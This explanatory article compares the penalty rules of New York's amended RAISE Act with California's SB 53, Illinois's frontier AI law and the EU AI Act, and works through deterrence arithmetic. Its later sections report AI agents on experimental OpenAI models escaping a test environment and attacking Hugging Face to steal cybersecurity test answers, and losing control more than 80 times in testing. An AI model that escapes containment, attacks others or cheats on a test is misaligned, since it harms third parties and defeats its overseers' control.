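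In late October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a more far-reaching bill, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0. It would let the attorney general seek court orders to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in New York. This would restore much of what the chapter amendment removed. The bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

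The bill would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). That would include well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. New York bills expire with each two-year legislative term, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one unless the legislature passes it before the end of 2026.

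### What could block enforcement?

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws in December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order instructs federal officials, and a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so StateScoop was wrong to describe it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws.

According to AI Agent Store's *Ethics & Safety Weekly AI News* (2026), the order directs:

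- the US attorney general to form a task force that challenges state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they are unconstitutional or that federal law overrides them;
- the Department of Commerce to review state AI laws within 90 days and identify targets for such challenges;
- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

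The order seeks to spare some state laws, such as those on children's online safety, but the RAISE Act is not one of them. CIO Dive noted that the act was the first state AI law enacted after the order, which makes it an obvious candidate for a challenge. A White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy."

The task force would still have to persuade a judge. It could argue that the Act unconstitutionally forces companies to speak by making them publish frameworks and risk assessments, or that it interferes with commerce between states. Reports on the ASSET Unit and the registration portal in November 2026 mentioned no lawsuit against the Act. If a court struck down one part, the Act's severability clause would keep the rest in force. For example, developers might no longer have to publish frameworks but could still owe penalties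 for failing to report incidents.

Congress has more power to block enforcement than the president does, because a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. Because the RAISE Act targets the development of models, the attorney general probably could not sue under it during those three years if the draft became law.

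As of November 18, the proposal was still a discussion draft that nobody had formally introduced, according to StateScoop. It is therefore very unlikely to become law before January 1.

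## How do the penalties compare with California's, and are they large enough to deter?

California and New York set the same maximum of $1 million for a first violation, but only New York's rises to $3 million for later ones. Neither state adjusts the maximum to the size of the company. The largest developers earn $3 million in revenue within minutes, so whether the penalties deter them depends mostly on the other consequences of a violation.

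### Two nearly identical clauses

New York's penalty clause follows California's SB 53 almost word for word. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025) and the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* penalize the same four failures, including a missing document and a developer's breach of its own framework.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended Act) |
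|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million |
| Who can owe it | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| For what | The four failures | The four failures |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
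| Penalty for failing to register | None (no registration) | $1,000 a day |

California had already cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 by 90 percent before Governor Hochul's redline adopted that bill's $1 million cap. An analysis by the California Assembly lists the reduction from $10 million among the amendments to SB 53. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further, with penalties of up to 10 percent of compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Both percentages are twice those in New York's bill of March 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53.

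Illinois set the same maximum penalties as New York in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's.

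Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to have a framework also starts in 2028, so Illinois cannot penalize a developer for breaking its framework before then. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed bill that preceded the signed text, makes failure to obtain an audit a fifth ground for the penalty. That version also includes New York's 72-hour deadline and a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register.

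### Five violations

The difference between the two states' maximum penalties grows with each repeat violation. Suppose a large frontier developer fails to report five critical safety incidents, and a court imposes the maximum penalty for each one.

- In California, it owes five times $1 million, or $5 million.
- Under New York's amended Act, it owes $1 million plus four times $3 million, or $13 million.
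- Under the 2025 text, it would have owed $10 million plus four times $30 million, or $130 million.

These sums are correct only if each repeat counts separately and the higher maximum does not require an earlier judgment, which no New York court has decided. If the higher maximum does require one, and the attorney general sues over all five failures at once, the New York total falls to $5 million and no longer exceeds California's.

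### One failure, several penalties

A developer can owe penalties in more than one state for the same conduct. Neither California's nor New York's penalty clause reduces a penalty because another state has already imposed one. Davis Wright Tremaine expects developers to deploy frontier models in all three states, and most of the duties concern documents that a company publishes once, on its own website. A developer that releases a model without a transparency report breaks the law in both California and New York, as does one that publishes a single framework for both states and then departs from it.

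Some conduct breaks only New York's law. Suppose a developer discovers on March 1, 2027 that it has lost control of a model and that someone was injured as a result. It reports the incident to both states on March 11. The report meets California's deadline of March 16 but misses New York's deadline of March 4 by a week, so New York's attorney general could seek up to $1 million.

A framework could also satisfy California's law but fall short of New York's more demanding wording. The simplest way for developers to avoid such problems is to follow the stricter rule everywhere. California may therefore receive reports sooner than its own law requires, because New York's deadline is shorter.

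### The maximums against revenue

A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 53 minutes. It takes in $10 million, the maximum penalty in the 2025 text, in less than nine hours.

Some developers are far larger. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, and Meta about $200 billion. Alphabet takes in $1 million roughly every 80 seconds, and Meta every two and a half minutes. Most of this money comes from advertising, but both states count the whole corporate group's revenue in deciding whether a developer is large, although the maximum penalty doesn't depend on revenue.

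By contrast, the European Union's AI Act sets a maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models of 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue and about $12 billion for one with Alphabet's revenue. The European Commission can impose the fine without suing, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. Under the Act's timetable, this power began on August 2, 2026.

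The Commission has to keep its fines proportionate, so they may fall below the maximum. But a maximum set as a percentage rises as a company grows, while the maximums in California, New York and Illinois do not rise even with inflation.

### California's record since January 2026

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, which makes it the best available guide to how New York's penalties might work. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have sought a penalty under it.

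The first public allegation of a violation of California's law came in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the framework required special safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

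OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and its tests indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

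A New York court could face the same argument in 2027. If a developer writes its promises loosely, it can later choose the reading that suits it, and the attorney general has to prove that reading wrong. Nolan wrote that penalties could run into millions of dollars depending on the severity and duration of the breach. They could reach that amount only if a court found several violations, since SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each and does not mention duration.

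In a much more serious event later, in July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days, trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The likely reason is that a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The California Assembly's analysis shows that the same round of amendments that cut the penalty also limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

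New York copied this definition, so the amended Act would probably not have required a report either. For an event like this one, it makes no difference whether the maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million or $30 million.

OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. The changes Constantin describes would affect what the law covers but not its penalties.

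Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. The California Attorney General's Office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued, but the caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies, which would resemble SB 53 violations.

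He can seek more under the older laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, restitution, the surrender of profits, and court orders to stop the alleged practices. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a false statement deceived. On that basis, the maximum per defendant would reach $1 million with 400 deceived customers and $2.5 billion with a million.

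OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

### When does a penalty deter?

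In the simplest model, a penalty deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of paying it, multiplied by its amount, exceeds what the company gains from the violation. If the chance is 10 percent and the penalty is $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000, so the penalty deters only violations that would gain the company less than that.

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $10 billion and compute costs of $1 billion. It has promised in its framework to test every new model for dangerous biological capabilities. The tests would delay its next release by two weeks and cost it $20 million in lost sales. It estimates a 30 percent chance of being penalized for skipping them, and assumes the penalty would be the maximum for a first violation.

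| Rule | Maximum | Expected cost at 30 percent | More than the $20 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Act | $1 million | $300,000 | No |
| 2025 text | $10 million | $3 million | No |
| March 2025 bill (5 percent of compute cost) | $50 million | $15 million | No |
| A fine of 3 percent of revenue, as in the EU | $300 million | $90 million | Yes |

The maximum penalty would have to be about $67 million to deter this developer. Under the amended Act, the developer would profit from skipping the tests even if it were certain to pay the penalty. The higher maximum in the 2025 text would not have deterred it either, so the cut matters less in this example than the debate over it might suggest.

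The result is different for duties that cost little to meet. If the same company could save $100,000 by skipping a transparency report, an expected penalty of $300,000 would be enough to make it comply. Reporting an incident to New York should also be fairly cheap, because the reports stay confidential. The penalties are therefore better suited to making companies file and publish documents than to making them delay a profitable model.

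Raising the chance of a penalty can work as well as raising the amount, but even a certain penalty of $1 million, the maximum, wouldn't outweigh a $20 million gain. California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists," according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The Illinois audits could help more. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material departure from the law's requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. New York's attorney general could then also learn of a skipped test that only an employee would otherwise know about.

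### Are the sums too small?

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) called the $1 million maximum "a high ceiling" that was likely to encourage compliance. This is plausible for the cheaper duties, but hard to defend for a company that earns the money back within an hour. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, has pointed out that SB 53 demands little, because a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its own choice and tell the truth about it. If the duties are that light, a company that breaks them has little excuse, and a low maximum is harder to justify.

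The main reply is that a violation can hurt a company in ways besides the penalty. A company known to have broken its safety promises may lose customers and employees, and investors may worry less about a $1 million penalty than about how the company is managed. Some evidence suggests that publicity matters. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and asked for a stricter law, although SB 53 required neither. However, outsiders already knew about the attack. According to a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. Concern for its reputation gives a company less reason to comply when it can expect to keep a violation secret.

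A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents. In the Iowa letter, the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve records of earlier intrusions, its internal investigations and any concerns about the safety of its testing, and warned of court sanctions if it didn't. In California, Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint.

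A revelation like that could cost a large developer far more than $1 million, especially if injured people could use the documents in their own lawsuits. But disclosure is slow and uncertain. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. And a company that fears what its documents would show can offer to settle early, since a low maximum penalty makes settling cheap.

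Penalties can also add up across states. If failing to report the five incidents broke the law in all three states, the maximums would total $31 million: $5 million in California and $13 million each in New York and Illinois. That is a substantial 6.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but only 0.31 percent for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

The lower maximum makes the most difference in the worst cases, because the 2025 text, like the amended Act, required courts to scale penalties to severity. This weakens the last defense of the lower sums, which is that they are proportionate because most violations of the amended Act would involve a late, missing or incomplete document. If a developer with no earlier violations deliberately concealed a loss of control that had killed people, a New York court could make it pay at most $1 million under the amended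 Act for failing to report the incident.
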